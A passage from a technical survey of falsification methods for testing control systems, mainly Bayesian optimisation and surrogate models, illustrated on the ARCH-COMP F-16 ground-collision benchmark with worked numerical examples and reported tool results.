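where T is a "temperature" that the algorithm gradually lowers. Suppose the current flight clears the ground by 120 feet and the new one clears it by 170. At a temperature of 100, the search accepts this step backwards 61 percent of the time, and at a temperature of 10, less than 1 percent of the time. Early on, it can climb out of a local minimum. Later it behaves almost like a plain downhill search. The temperature has to suit the units of the score. A starting temperature of 100 makes sense for feet, but if the altitude were in miles, the search would accept nearly every step and wander at random.

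CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, works with a group of points. It keeps a bell-shaped cloud of probability over the box, with a centre, a width and a direction in which it stretches. In each generation, the algorithm:

1. draws a handful of points from the cloud, typically seven in three dimensions;
2. simulates a flight from each and ranks them by robustness;
3. moves the centre towards the best three or so;
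4. stretches the cloud in the directions that led to good points and narrows it in the others.

On the F-16, the cloud should drift towards steep dives and large bank angles. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't affect the search. The scale problem remains, because the "min" discards all but one of the margins before CMA-ES ranks the scores.

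These methods need only the scores, but a little more information makes it possible to calculate which changes would lower the score. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, first find a flight's critical time, the moment that determines its robustness. In the 120-foot flight, this would be the low point at 6.4 seconds. They then use linear approximations of the closed loop to calculate which small change in the starting condition or input would bring the system closer to a violation at that moment. Fixing the moment avoids the corners that "min" creates, but the method can still end in a local minimum, so they combine it with random sampling or simulated annealing.

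The method was tested on simulated systems with neural-network controllers, though not on an F-16, and in the case study it found violations that black-box methods missed. Its use for flight control is limited because it needs the linear approximations and doesn't cover networks whose activation functions have a corner, such as the widely used ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

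### S-TaLiRo, Ψ-TaLiRo and Breach

Researchers rarely write the software for this from scratch. S-TaLiRo and Breach, both for MATLAB, run the simulation, compute the robustness and supply search methods. Ψ-TaLiRo (also written PSY-TaLiRo) is the Python version of S-TaLiRo. Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues (2021) built it because researchers in robotics and autonomy were increasingly writing their systems in Python, and calling Python from MATLAB was inefficient.

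A user gives Ψ-TaLiRo a system, an STL requirement, an optimiser and options, including the search box. Ψ-TaLiRo combines the system and the requirement into one function that takes a list of numbers and returns a robustness value. The optimiser calls this function repeatedly and never interacts with the aircraft directly. The system can be a set of differential equations or any program that returns a time-stamped record of its behaviour.

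The tool by Thibeault and colleagues includes uniform random search and two methods from a standard Python library. Dual annealing is a form of simulated annealing, and basin-hopping alternates random jumps with downhill searches. Users can also add their own search methods. The tool can stop at the first negative value or keep looking for lower ones until it reaches its simulation limit.

Many of the competition's tools share these foundations. According to Khandait and colleagues, ARIsTEO extends S-TaLiRo, ATheNA uses S-TaLiRo to compute robustness, and ForeSee runs on Breach. Because such tools can have much of their code in common, a difference between two of them may come from one component, such as the rule for choosing the next test.

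### ForeSee's answer to the scale problem

Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that avoids comparing margins in different units. For a requirement with two parts, the method works on one part at a time, choosing between them as a gambler would choose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. It tries both parts and gives more simulations to the one whose robustness the search has lowered more, relative to the size of that part's earlier values. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to the results.

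ForeSee, a later tool from some of the same researchers, extends the idea to formulas with many nested parts. It treats the formula as a tree that branches at every "and" and "or". Each search follows one path down the tree, measures robustness only along that path, and checks whether the remaining parts are true or false. With the altitude and g requirement, one search would push the altitude down and check only whether the g-force stayed within its limits. Another would push the g-force up and check only whether the aircraft hit the ground. A violation of either kind would still count.

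Monte Carlo tree search selects which path to try next, trying paths that have worked well more often but returning to the others in case they improve. At the end of each path, ForeSee runs the optimiser CMA-ES, which ran for ten generations at a time in the competition. Khandait and colleagues say ForeSee's developers chose CMA-ES because it outperformed the other optimisers.

The drawback is that ForeSee has to use simulations to find out which path is useful. This brings no benefit on the competition's F-16 requirement, because the formula contains a single atom. There is only one path, so the search should amount to ordinary CMA-ES.

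### When a surrogate is worth its cost

Direct methods choose the next flight almost instantly but may need many flights. A surrogate can reduce the number of flights, but fitting it and searching it take time. In Bayesian optimisation, for example, the tool updates its surrogate after each flight before it picks another. The total time is

N × (s + c),

where N is the number of simulations, s is the time for one simulation and c is the time to choose the next one.

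Suppose a direct search needs 200 simulations and takes no time to choose, while a surrogate search needs only 50. The surrogate search is faster if 50 × (s + c) is less than 200 × s, which means that c must be less than 3s. More generally, if the surrogate divides the number of simulations by k, it saves time when

c < (k − 1) × s.

In this example, the surrogate takes five seconds to choose each test. The table applies these invented numbers to a one-second simulation and a one-hour simulation.

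| One simulation takes | Direct search, 200 runs | Surrogate search, 50 runs | Break-even choosing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 200 seconds | 300 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 1 hour | 200 hours | 50 hours and 4 minutes | 3 hours |

With the one-second simulation, the surrogate makes the search 50% longer, although it needs only a quarter as many runs. With the one-hour simulation, it saves more than six days, and the time spent choosing runs hardly matters. Some simulations are this slow, and ARIsTEO was designed for models that take hours to run once.

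The F-16 model is fairly fast to simulate. *f16 flight dynamics* reports that simulating a two-minute flight with ground-collision avoidance took 0.62 seconds in C++, and 4.0 or 4.9 seconds in an existing Python version, depending on whether the Numba compiler was on. If run time is proportional to flight time, the competition's 15-second flight takes between 0.08 and 0.6 seconds. To save time overall, a surrogate that cuts the number of flights to a quarter would have to choose each flight in less than about 0.2 seconds with the C++ code, or 1.9 seconds with the slowest version. The competition's full allowance of 1,500 flights would take only 2 to 15 minutes.

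Some new search methods take far longer per test than an F-16 simulation does. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model to choose each test. Depending on the language model, their search took 4.4 to 81.8 seconds per test on the car benchmark, including the simulation. In 81.8 seconds, the slowest F-16 code could simulate about 130 flights and the C++ code about 1,000.

So saving time is a weak reason to use a surrogate on this F-16 model. The F-16 model is still useful for measuring how many simulations a method needs, which is what the competition reports. The time saved matters more when the same method is used on a slower test. Thibeault and colleagues also designed Ψ-TaLiRo for tests that connect real flight hardware to a simulator. Such a test typically runs in real time, so a 15-second flight takes at least 15 seconds. At 15 seconds per run, the direct search's 200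 runs would take 50 minutes, and the surrogate search's 50 runs would take about 17, including five seconds to choose each run.

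## Surrogates that predict the safety margin

A Gaussian process is a surrogate that predicts the robustness of flights a tool hasn't simulated and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. On the competition's F-16 test, robustness is the lowest altitude of the flight, so the surrogate predicts the aircraft's safety margin in feet. The uncertainty matters because a predicted margin of 180 feet is much less reassuring in a part of the search box the tool has never tried than in one where it has simulated many flights.

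### The Gaussian process

The model starts from three assumptions about the margins. The prior mean μ is a guess that applies everywhere in the box. The prior standard deviation σ is the typical distance between the true margins and that guess. The kernel k is a formula for how closely the margins at two points are related. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

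where ℓ is a length. Points much closer together than ℓ should have almost the same margin, and a flight at one point carries almost no information about points several lengths away.

Suppose the tool has simulated n flights, at x₁ to xₙ, with margins y₁ to yₙ. The posterior mean m and posterior variance s², which take those flights into account, are

m(x) = μ + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ)

s²(x) = σ² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

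Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each simulated point, and K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the simulated points. The first formula starts from the prior mean and adds a weighted sum of the differences between the observed margins and that mean. The second formula doesn't use the observed margins, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends only on which points were simulated. If a simulation includes random effects such as gusts, the tool adds the variance they cause in the margin to the diagonal of K. The F-16 simulation is deterministic, so it doesn't need this.

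In an invented example, the only input is the steepness of the dive, scaled from 0 (the shallowest dive in the box) to 1 (the steepest). The prior mean is 300 feet, the prior standard deviation is 200 feet and the kernel length is 0.5. One flight at 0 cleared the ground by 400 feet, and another at 0.5 cleared it by 200 feet.

To predict the margin at 1.0, the model needs the correlations between the points. The kernel gives 0.61 for points half a unit apart and 0.14 for points a whole unit apart. With these values, the formula gives the flight at 0 a weight of −0.37 and the flight at 0.5 a weight of 0.83. The first margin was 100 feet above the prior mean and the second 100 feet below it, so

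m(1) = 300 − 0.37 × 100 − 0.83 × 100 = 180 feet.

The weights depend only on where the flights were. The first is negative because the model partly extends the trend between the two flights to 1.0. A higher margin at 0, with the same margin at 0.5, would tilt that trend further downwards and lower the prediction. The standard deviation at 1.0 is about 148 feet. It would be zero at either simulated point and close to 200 feet at a point far from both. Two standard deviations below the prediction is about −115 feet, so a crash at 1.0 can't be ruled out, and the point is worth testing even though the predicted margin looks comfortable.

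### The Bayesian optimisation loop

Bayesian optimisation uses the prediction and the uncertainty to choose each new flight:

1. Simulate an initial set of flights spread over the box.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results, usually adjusting the kernel length at the same time.
3. Search the box for the point with the best value of an acquisition function, a formula that scores how useful a test there would be. This step needs no simulation, so the tool can try thousands of points.
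4. Simulate the flight from that point and compute its robustness.
5. Stop if the robustness is negative. Otherwise add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

The acquisition function has to balance points with a low predicted margin against points where the prediction is uncertain. One rule picks the point with the smallest lower confidence bound,

LCB(x) = m(x) − κ s(x),

where a larger κ favours uncertain points. The example above used κ = 2. Another rule picks the point with the largest expected improvement,

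EI(x) = (y* − m(x)) Φ(z) + s(x) φ(z), with z = (y* − m(x)) / s(x).

Here y* is the lowest margin so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The result is the average number of feet by which the new flight would lower y*, counting zero if it doesn't lower it. The table applies both rules to the example, where y* is 200 feet.

| Input | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Expected improvement | Chance of a crash |
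|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 300 ft | 35 ft | 230 ft | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.75 | 158 ft | 78 ft | 3 ft | 56 ft | 2% |
| 1.0 | 180 ft | 148 ft | −115 ft | 69 ft | 11% |

The lowest prediction is at 0.75, but both rules select 1.0, where the model is less certain and a crash is about five times as likely.

Suppose the flight at 1.0 clears the ground by 60 feet. After the update, the predicted margin at 0.75 drops to 99 feet and its standard deviation to 27 feet. The lower bound is now above zero along the whole line. After three flights, the predicted probability of a crash is small everywhere on the line, but this conclusion depends heavily on the kernel.

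Expected improvement counts any reduction in the lowest margin, such as one from 200 feet to 150, even when neither value is a crash. Falsification requires only a negative margin, so a rule based on the probability of a crash may suit it better. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) tested an adjusted rule of this sort, along with the lower confidence bound and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws one random function from the Gaussian process and tests its lowest point. The choice of rule noticeably changed the number of simulations needed on some benchmark problems.

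### BEACON on the F-16

A single model of the whole box can be inaccurate, and plain Bayesian optimisation may then concentrate on one promising area and overlook others. To address this, BEACON fits a small model inside a local zone and moves the zone the way the CMA-ES method shifts and reshapes a cloud of test points.

After an initial random sample, BEACON takes the five flights with the lowest robustness and computes the mean and standard deviation of each input. The next zone extends one standard deviation either side of each mean. BEACON simulates 20 flights in this zone, choosing them by the lower confidence bound, and uses the five with the lowest robustness to set the following zone. If two zones fail to lower the minimum robustness, the search moves to an unexplored part of the box. BEACON adapts the centre and width for each input as CMA-ES does, but it leaves out CMA-ES's diagonal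 stretching, so its zones can't follow an unsafe region that runs diagonally across the box.

The F-16 experiment in *BEACON* used the stock controller and the competition's altitude requirement. It varied altitude from 900 to 4,000 feet, speed from 340 to 740 feet per second, and roll, pitch and yaw over the ranges of the 2019 competition, where the aircraft starts pointing straight down or slightly past vertical. The experiment ran BEACON and plain Bayesian optimisation 150 times each at every simulation budget, and ran CMA-ES 150 times with no limit on simulations.

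| Flights allowed | BEACON | Plain Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.9% | 77.3% |
| 200 | 84.2% | 78.8% |
| 300 | 84.2% | 78.7% |
| 400 | 85.5% | 80.1% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 81.4% |

CMA-ES had a violation rate of 53.9 percent and used 6,442 flights on average. The paper uses "violation rate" to mean the share of simulated flights that end in a crash, whereas a falsification rate counts the runs that find at least one counterexample. A tool can therefore reach a high violation rate by simulating nearly the same crash 80 times in one unsafe region.

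Crashes are also common in this box. By the pull-up formula used earlier for the competition's dive, an aircraft in a vertical dive needs about 800 feet to recover at 340 feet per second, and about 3,800 feet at 740. Across the box, roughly two fifths of the starting points are too low for a 5-g pull-up, even ignoring the altitude lost while rolling. A random search might therefore score 40 percent or more, and CMA-ES may have done little better than chance. The experiment had no random baseline to compare against. The competition's requirement can be much harder to falsify. In *Inside the Box*, Khandait (2022) ran random search on it ten times, with 2,000 flights each time, and found no counterexample.

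On two of the other four test systems, a small car climbing a hill and a car's automatic transmission, BEACON's advantage was largest with few simulations. With 100 simulations of the hill climb, its violation rate was 75 percent, against 52 percent for plain Bayesian optimisation. With 500 simulations of the transmission, plain Bayesian optimisation had the higher rate, at 86 percent against BEACON's 75 percent. On the neural controller that levitates a magnet, BEACON's rate was higher for every number of simulations tested, by 5 percentage points with 100 simulations and by 9 or 10 with more. On a fuel-control system, the two methods' rates were about the same for every number of simulations.

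### Trust regions and prior knowledge

Ramezani and colleagues made two changes to plain Bayesian optimisation, each based on an existing method. The first method, TuRBO, also keeps the model local, but adjusts the size of the zone according to whether the search is succeeding. This zone, called a trust region, is a box centred on the best point so far. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) describes a version with a single region. The region doubles in size after a set number of successes in a row and halves after a set number of failures. When it becomes too small, the search starts again with a new region. In the paper's settings, the region reaches that point after seven halvings from its initial size.

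The second method, πBO, uses an engineer's guess about where failures are likely. The engineer expresses the guess as a probability distribution π over the box, and the tool multiplies the acquisition function by

π(x)^(β/n),

where n is the number of the current iteration and β expresses confidence in the guess. As n grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the guess loses its influence. Shahrooei and colleagues used a β of 0.7. With that value, if the engineer considers one point a tenth as likely as another, the tool cuts its score to about a fifth on the first iteration but by only 3 percent on the fiftieth. A wrong guess therefore costs some simulations but doesn't permanently hide a region.

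A useful guess is that failures occur at the edges of the box. Ramezani and colleagues got this idea from SNOBFIT, an earlier search method that did well on falsification benchmarks and often tried extreme values when robustness didn't indicate where to search next. It also makes sense for the competition's F-16 test, where the steepest dives and largest bank angles leave the least room to recover.

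In the benchmark tests, local models significantly improved results on the problems that were hard to falsify, and prior knowledge helped most when the tool could run only a few simulations.

### Several requirements at once

Engineers often join several requirements with "and" so that one simulation checks them all. A surrogate fitted to the combined robustness is trained only on the smallest margin from each flight, so it has the same scale problem, in which the margin on a g limit can mask how close the aircraft came to the ground.

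Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos, in *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements*, fit a separate Gaussian process to each requirement. Their method, minBO, uses the same flights for all the models, because calculating another margin from a recorded flight takes little compute. It then finds the point with the largest expected improvement for each requirement and simulates the best of these points. Using separate models keeps the g data from masking the altitude data. The search still depends on units, though, because the last step compares an improvement in feet with an improvement in g.

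The F-16 test of minBO used the aircraft's stock controller and three requirements. The aircraft must stay above the ground for 15 seconds, the autopilot must eventually switch off, and the roll and pitch must be within narrow ranges when it does. With up to 300 flights per run, minBO found a counterexample in all 50 runs, after 16.3 flights on average. Plain Bayesian optimisation succeeded in 38 runs, and those took 24.5 flights on average. On a car's transmission, where the margins had similar scales, the two methods did about equally well.

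The F-16 result is good evidence that separate models help when margins differ in scale, but minBO may not have found 50 crashes, because the results don't distinguish crashes from violations of the other two requirements. The published formula gives the permitted pitch as a range from 0.28 to 0.28, which almost any flight would fall outside, so the formula probably contains a rounding error or misprint.

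Fitting a model for every requirement becomes slow when there are many. Khandait developed a method called LS-emiBO that fits only a few:

1. Train a classifier on past simulations to predict which requirement has the smallest margin at any point in the box.
2. Use the classifier to estimate how often each requirement has the smallest margin, and select a few of them accordingly. Khandait's tests used two.
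3. Fit a Gaussian process to each of the selected requirements.
4. Multiply each requirement's expected improvement by the probability that its margin will be the lowest at that point, add up the results, and simulate the point with the highest total.

ConBO-LS, which competes in ARCH-COMP, appears to be a later form of LS-emiBO from the same research group. LS-emiBO reduces to plain Bayesian optimisation when there is only one requirement, as in the competition's F-16 test, so what LS-emiBO adds is unlikely to help ConBO-LS there.

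Khandait's results also show that the time spent choosing tests can outweigh the time saved by running fewer simulations. In a problem where five cars in a line had to keep their distances, LS-emiBO needed 211 simulations on average, and random search needed 801. But simulation took only 21 percent of LS-emiBO's running time, so its total time was equivalent to about 1,010 simulations, more than random search took. In another problem, where a neural network levitated a magnet, LS-emiBO needed 47 simulations and random search needed 713. Including the time spent choosing tests, LS-emiBO's total time was equivalent to only about 126 simulations.

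### Cheap and expensive simulators

Another way to save time is to run some of the tests on a cheaper, less accurate simulator. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation chooses both the next test and the simulator to run it on. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, introduced the method to falsification. It links the robustness on the two simulators by

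ρ_expensive(x) = η ρ_cheap(x) + gap(x),

where η is a constant and the gap has its own Gaussian process. Suppose η is 1 and past flights show that the cheap simulator overestimates the margin by about 150 feet in steep dives. If it then predicts a margin of 120 feet for a new steep dive, the linked model expects −30 feet on the expensive simulator, and the point is worth an expensive test.

To choose a test, the method estimates how much each possible simulation would reduce the uncertainty about where the lowest robustness lies, and divides this by the computation it requires. In the 2022 experiments, a computationally heavy simulation counted as five light ones, so it had to be more than five times as informative to be worth running.

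These experiments used controllers trained with reinforcement learning on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and landing a spacecraft on the moon. To make the less accurate simulators, the researchers added sensor noise to the accurate one or rounded its variables to two decimal places. The method reduced the number of runs of the accurate simulator by 10 to 24 percent on average, depending on the problem and the kind of inaccuracy.

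In their 2024 paper, Shahrooei and colleagues kept the cart and the lander, added three driving tasks, and compared versions of the method with two and three simulators. They also used measurements to set the ratio of computation between simulators, which they had previously assumed. The table gives the reduction in computation per confirmed counterexample, relative to Bayesian optimisation on the high-fidelity simulator alone.

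| Test system | Cost of the most expensive simulator relative to the cheapest | Saving in the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 20.8 | 32% and 50% |
| Lunar lander | 4.5 | 65% and 69% |
| Highway driving | 14.5 | 18% and 26% |
| Merging into traffic | 2.6 | 3% and 58% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 61% and 70% |

A high ratio of computation between the high-fidelity and low-fidelity simulators didn't guarantee a large saving. The lunar lander had one of the lowest ratios and one of the largest savings, because its low-fidelity simulators behaved much like the high-fidelity one and most of the failures they found were real.

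The researchers compared the simulators' computing requirements by multiplying the ratio of their running times by a measure of how similar their trajectories were, so a 60 percent saving on this scale may not be a 60 percent saving in hours. Some of the low-fidelity simulators also represent a different system. In the lowest-fidelity cart simulator, the controller pushes with half the force it has in the highest-fidelity one. An engineer would more likely have a simplified model of the same aircraft, and the savings might then be different.

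For the same number of simulations, Bayesian optimisation on the high-fidelity simulator alone found more real counterexamples than the multi-fidelity method in every system except the lander. The multi-fidelity method saves compute because many of its simulations run on faster, lower-fidelity simulators. TuRBO, running only on the high-fidelity simulator, found the most counterexamples on the cart, highway and merging tasks. On the highway task, it also used less compute per counterexample than the three-simulator version of the multi-fidelity method.

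None of these experiments used an F-16. The pull-up formula could serve as the low-fidelity simulator for the F-16, since it gives a rough margin almost instantly, but the full simulation already takes less than a second, so this would save little time. Multi-fidelity search would be more useful when the high-fidelity test is an expensive one on real flight hardware and the F-16 simulation can serve as the low-fidelity test.

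### Where the predictions fail

A surrogate can help a search on one requirement but make it worse on another. In Khandait's tests on a car's transmission, Bayesian optimisation found violations of one speed limit in all ten runs, after 106 simulations on average, while random search found none in any run within 2,000 simulations. On another requirement, which limited the speed only if the engine stayed below 3,000 revolutions per minute, random search succeeded in all ten runs and Bayesian optimisation in only seven. Including the failed runs, Bayesian optimisation used more than three times as many simulations as random search.

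The number of flights needed to cover a box grows quickly with the number of inputs. Testing every combination of three values per input takes 9 flights for two inputs, 243 for five and 59,049 for ten. Ramezani and colleagues put the practical limit for one standard form of Bayesian optimisation at about ten inputs. Some methods search a random low-dimensional slice of the box instead, but an engineer has to choose the number of dimensions in the slice and has no reliable way to do so. The competition's F-16 test has only three inputs, and yaw shouldn't matter. A kernel with a separate length scale for each input can adapt to this, because a very large length scale for yaw makes the model's predictions nearly the same for all headings.

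**Jumps and flat stretches.** The squared-exponential kernel assumes that robustness changes smoothly. If it drops suddenly from 300 feet to −50, the model fits a gradual slope between the flights on either side and misplaces the edge of the unsafe region. If robustness is constant over a large area, the model has no trend to follow. *BEACON* lists jumps as a limitation, even though its zones are local. Ramezani and colleagues argue that shrinking a trust region helps because a small region may avoid the jump.

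Khandait gives an example in which robustness leads the search away from the failures. The system starts somewhere in a square, and it fails only if it starts within a smaller square that covers 1/400 of the area. Many trajectories that start elsewhere pass close to an unsafe zone without entering it, so their low robustness scores draw the search away from the smaller square. With 300 simulations per run, random search found a failure in 17 of 50 runs, and PySOAR, which fits Gaussian processes to robustness, did so in 11 of 50. The difference could be due to chance, but the surrogate didn't help. A variant that also steered towards modes of the system that the search hadn't yet visited succeeded in 39 runs.

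The variant needs to know the system's modes, so it can't treat the system as a black box. The F-16's recovery logic is a state machine with a few known modes, so a similar search should be possible for it. Other methods, such as Part-X, continue past the first failure and estimate how much of the input region is unsafe.

A badly chosen kernel length can cause the search to miss an unsafe region. In the invented example, three flights cleared the ground by 400, 200 and 60 feet. With a kernel length of 0.5, the model predicts 99 feet at 0.75, with a lower bound of 45. With a length of 0.1, it predicts 285 feet with a lower bound of −114, because the nearest flights are too far away to be informative. The first model rates the gap between 0.5 and 1.0 as almost certainly safe, so it would not direct the search there even if the gap contained a narrow unsafe region. The second model would, because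 it treats the gap as unexplored.

The prior mean has a similar effect. Shahrooei and colleagues set it to zero, which would be ground level in the F-16 test. With only the first two flights of the example, a zero mean would lower the prediction at 1.0 from 180 feet to 19 feet.

Tools usually choose the kernel length that best fits the flights so far, but several lengths may fit a handful of flights about equally well. An engineer can test the model by leaving out one flight at a time and predicting its margin from the others. If many true margins fall more than two standard deviations from the predictions, the model is overconfident, and a search based on it may neglect barely tested parts of the box.

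## Surrogates that imitate the aircraft or propose tests directly

A Gaussian process reduces each simulated flight to one number, its robustness. Other surrogates imitate the flight itself. They predict the altitude at every moment from a starting attitude, and a monitor computes the robustness of the predicted flight. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 14 methods, of which six imitate only the system and eight also predict the test result. Imitating only the system keeps the robustness calculation exact. It also gets more data from each run, because a 15-second F-16 flight supplies 1,501 altitude samples but only one robustness value.

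Some tools also train a network to propose the tests. All the F-16 results in this section are for the stock controller.

### The refinement loop

Most of these tools repeat the same loop:

1. Simulate some flights and fit the surrogate to them.
2. Search the surrogate for a starting condition that violates the requirement or comes close to it.
3. Simulate the flight from that condition in the original simulator.
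4. If the flight violates the requirement, report a counterexample. Otherwise add the flight to the data, refit the surrogate and go back to step 2.

A spurious counterexample is a starting condition for which the surrogate violates the requirement but the original simulation doesn't. Suppose the surrogate predicts that a flight starting with 50 degrees of bank and a 71-degree dive will descend to −40 feet. The tool replays the flight in the original simulator, and the aircraft clears the ground by 35 feet. The tool then discards the counterexample and refits the surrogate, which should now predict a margin near 35 feet for similar flights.

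False alarms like this are to be expected because the search looks for the surrogate's lowest predictions, and a prediction can be low because the flight is dangerous or because the surrogate is wrong. Each false alarm requires one simulation, but it adds data where the surrogate's predictions were too low.

Because of the replay, every failure the tool reports is real in the simulator. But the replay doesn't catch crashes that the surrogate predicts to be safe. If the surrogate predicts a 200-foot margin for a flight that would actually crash, the search won't propose that flight, so the tool never simulates it and the error stays in the surrogate. A tool can use up its whole budget this way and report nothing, even though the box contains an unsafe region.

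A replayed failure is also meaningful only if the formula expresses the intended requirement. Nejati and colleagues report that in the 2020 competition, their formula for a line of cars had two positions swapped. Their tool "falsified" it on the first simulation in all 50 runs. The next year, after they had corrected the formula and the simulation length, the tool found no counterexample in 50 runs.

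### ARIsTEO: a linear input-output model

That tool was ARIsTEO, which predicts each output from the most recent outputs and inputs. In the competition it used an ARX model (autoregressive with external inputs). For one input u and one output y, the model is

yₜ = a₁yₜ₋₁ + a₂yₜ₋₂ + b₁uₜ₋₂ + b₂uₜ₋₃.

Fitting the model only requires choosing the four coefficients, or four matrices if there are several inputs and outputs. S-TaLiRo then searches the model as it would search the original system, using up to 300 model runs in the competition settings. ARIsTEO replays the worst run on the original system and refits the model if the run was a false alarm.

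ARIsTEO's developers built it for slow systems, such as an industrial satellite model that takes an average of 84 minutes to simulate one day. Running all their experiments on that model could have taken about 50 years. They therefore ran some of them on faster models and estimated how long the same number of simulations would take on a slow one. ARIsTEO's advantage on slow systems is thus partly an estimate.

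ARIsTEO has not found a counterexample on the F-16. It couldn't process the benchmark in 2020, and it failed in all 50 runs in 2021 and all 10 in 2022, with at most 300 flights per run.

The model's simplicity may be part of the reason. The F-16 test has no inputs after the start, so the three starting angles presumably enter the model as constant inputs. The predicted altitude at any moment is then a linear function of the angles, and the lowest predicted flight is always at a corner of the box. A steep, heavily banked corner is a sensible first test, but if the aircraft doesn't crash there, the model has too few coefficients to fit the new result. It may keep proposing nearly the same flight when the crashes are a few degrees away.

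### FReaK: more variables, simpler motion

FReaK also searches a linear model, but first it adds variables that make the motion closer to linear. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, introduced it. A small invented system shows the idea:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = 0.8 yₜ + xₜ².

The square makes the second equation nonlinear, but we can remove it by adding a third variable, z = x². Squaring the first equation gives zₜ₊₁ = 0.81 zₜ, and the second equation becomes yₜ₊₁ = 0.8 yₜ + zₜ. The system now has three variables, but its equations are all linear and describe the original motion exactly.

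This is called Koopman linearization. The tool doesn't have a black-box system's equations, so it can't use them to determine which variables to add. Instead, it evaluates a chosen list of functions of the state along the simulated flights and fits the matrix that best predicts each sample from the one before.

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, point out that many nonlinear systems have no finite list of functions that makes the motion exactly linear, and that the usual way of fitting the matrix struggles with systems that have several resting points or repeating orbits.

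The extra variables can also cause false alarms. In the invented system, z must equal x² at the start. A solver that treated x and z as independent could choose x = 0.2 and z = 0.9, a state the system can't be in.

Once it has a linear model, FReaK computes the reachable set, which contains every state the model can reach from the permitted starting conditions and inputs. This takes little more than a matrix multiplication per time step, and FReaK doesn't have to simulate starting points one by one. It then searches the set for the worst trajectory by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers.

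The whole numbers represent choices. On the F-16 test, the solver has to choose the moment at which the aircraft is lowest. If hₖ is the predicted altitude at sample k, one way to write the problem is

minimise r, subject to r ≥ hₖ − M(1 − bₖ) for every k, and b₀ + b₁ + … = 1.

Each bₖ is 0 or 1, and M is a very large number. Setting one bₖ to 1 forces r to be at least the altitude at that moment, while M cancels the condition at all the other moments. The smallest possible r is therefore the lowest altitude reached on any flight. The solver finds the surrogate's true minimum, whereas a search that samples the surrogate may miss it.

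Bak and colleagues tested FReaK on the 2022 competition benchmarks. It needed fewer simulations than any participating tool on 16 of 19 benchmarks, and it reliably found counterexamples on three benchmarks where no other tool did so consistently. But *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* lists the F-16 as one of two benchmarks in its comparison that FReaK could not falsify.

The obstacle on the F-16 is more likely to be the linear model than the optimisation. The recovery logic switches from rolling to pulling up at a time that depends on the starting bank angle, and one matrix has to describe the motion both before and after the switch. The optimisation is probably manageable, because the requirement contains a single "always" and a solver could therefore handle the 1,501 samples one at a time, as separate linear problems.

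For requirements with several nested time operators, the optimisation becomes hard to solve. Twenty yes-or-no variables allow about a million combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues, 2025) replaces these variables with a weighted version of robustness, which leaves an ordinary linear program. It also weights the data when fitting the Koopman model, to compensate for the model's inaccuracies. On a set of competition benchmarks, the weighting reduced the computation and the number of simulations, although the published summary gives no separate result for the F-16. The weighted program may not return the surrogate's exact worst flight, but this matters little as long as the tool replays whatever flight the program returns.

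### FlexiFal: a network to attack or a tree to read

FlexiFal can use either of two surrogates. The first is a neural network that takes a starting state, the inputs and a time, and predicts the system's state at that time. *Data-Driven Falsification* used a network with five hidden layers for the F-16 and trained it on 3.5 million samples. Generating the data took 27 minutes, and training took 1.4 hours.

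FlexiFal searches the network with adversarial attacks, methods that researchers developed to find small changes in an input that make a network give a wrong answer. The fastest in the tests was projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a point in the search box.
2. Calculate which change in the inputs would move the network's prediction fastest towards a violation.
3. Take a small step in that direction, and move back to the edge of the box if the step went outside it.
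4. Repeat until the network predicts a violation or the time runs out.

FlexiFal can also use neural network verification tools such as Nnenum, which analyse the network over the whole box. A proof that the surrogate network never predicts a crash would not apply to the aircraft itself.

After a false alarm, FlexiFal removes the failed point from the search box and searches the same network again without retraining it. This takes little computation, but the neighbouring points are still in the box, and the network's predictions for them are probably wrong too. On an oscillator benchmark, one run made nine such removals before it found a real counterexample.

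The network surrogate didn't work on the F-16. Projected gradient descent reached the one-hour time limit, and Nnenum exceeded its 6 gigabytes of memory. The network approach succeeded on just 14 of 37 test problems, partly because it can only handle requirements of the form "never enter this region".

The second surrogate is a decision tree, which succeeded on 33 of the 37. It doesn't imitate the flight at all. Like a Gaussian process, it predicts robustness directly, but it does so by dividing the search box into smaller boxes:

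1. Simulate random flights and compute the robustness of each.
2. Split the flights into two groups at a threshold on one input, chosen so that robustness varies as little as possible within each group. Split the groups again in the same way. Each final group is a leaf, and the tree predicts the average robustness of its flights.
3. Select the leaves with a negative prediction, or the leaf closest to zero if there are none.
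4. Collect the thresholds on the path from the leaf back to the top of the tree.
5. Simulate random flights that satisfy all these thresholds. If too few of them fail, add them to the data and build a new tree.

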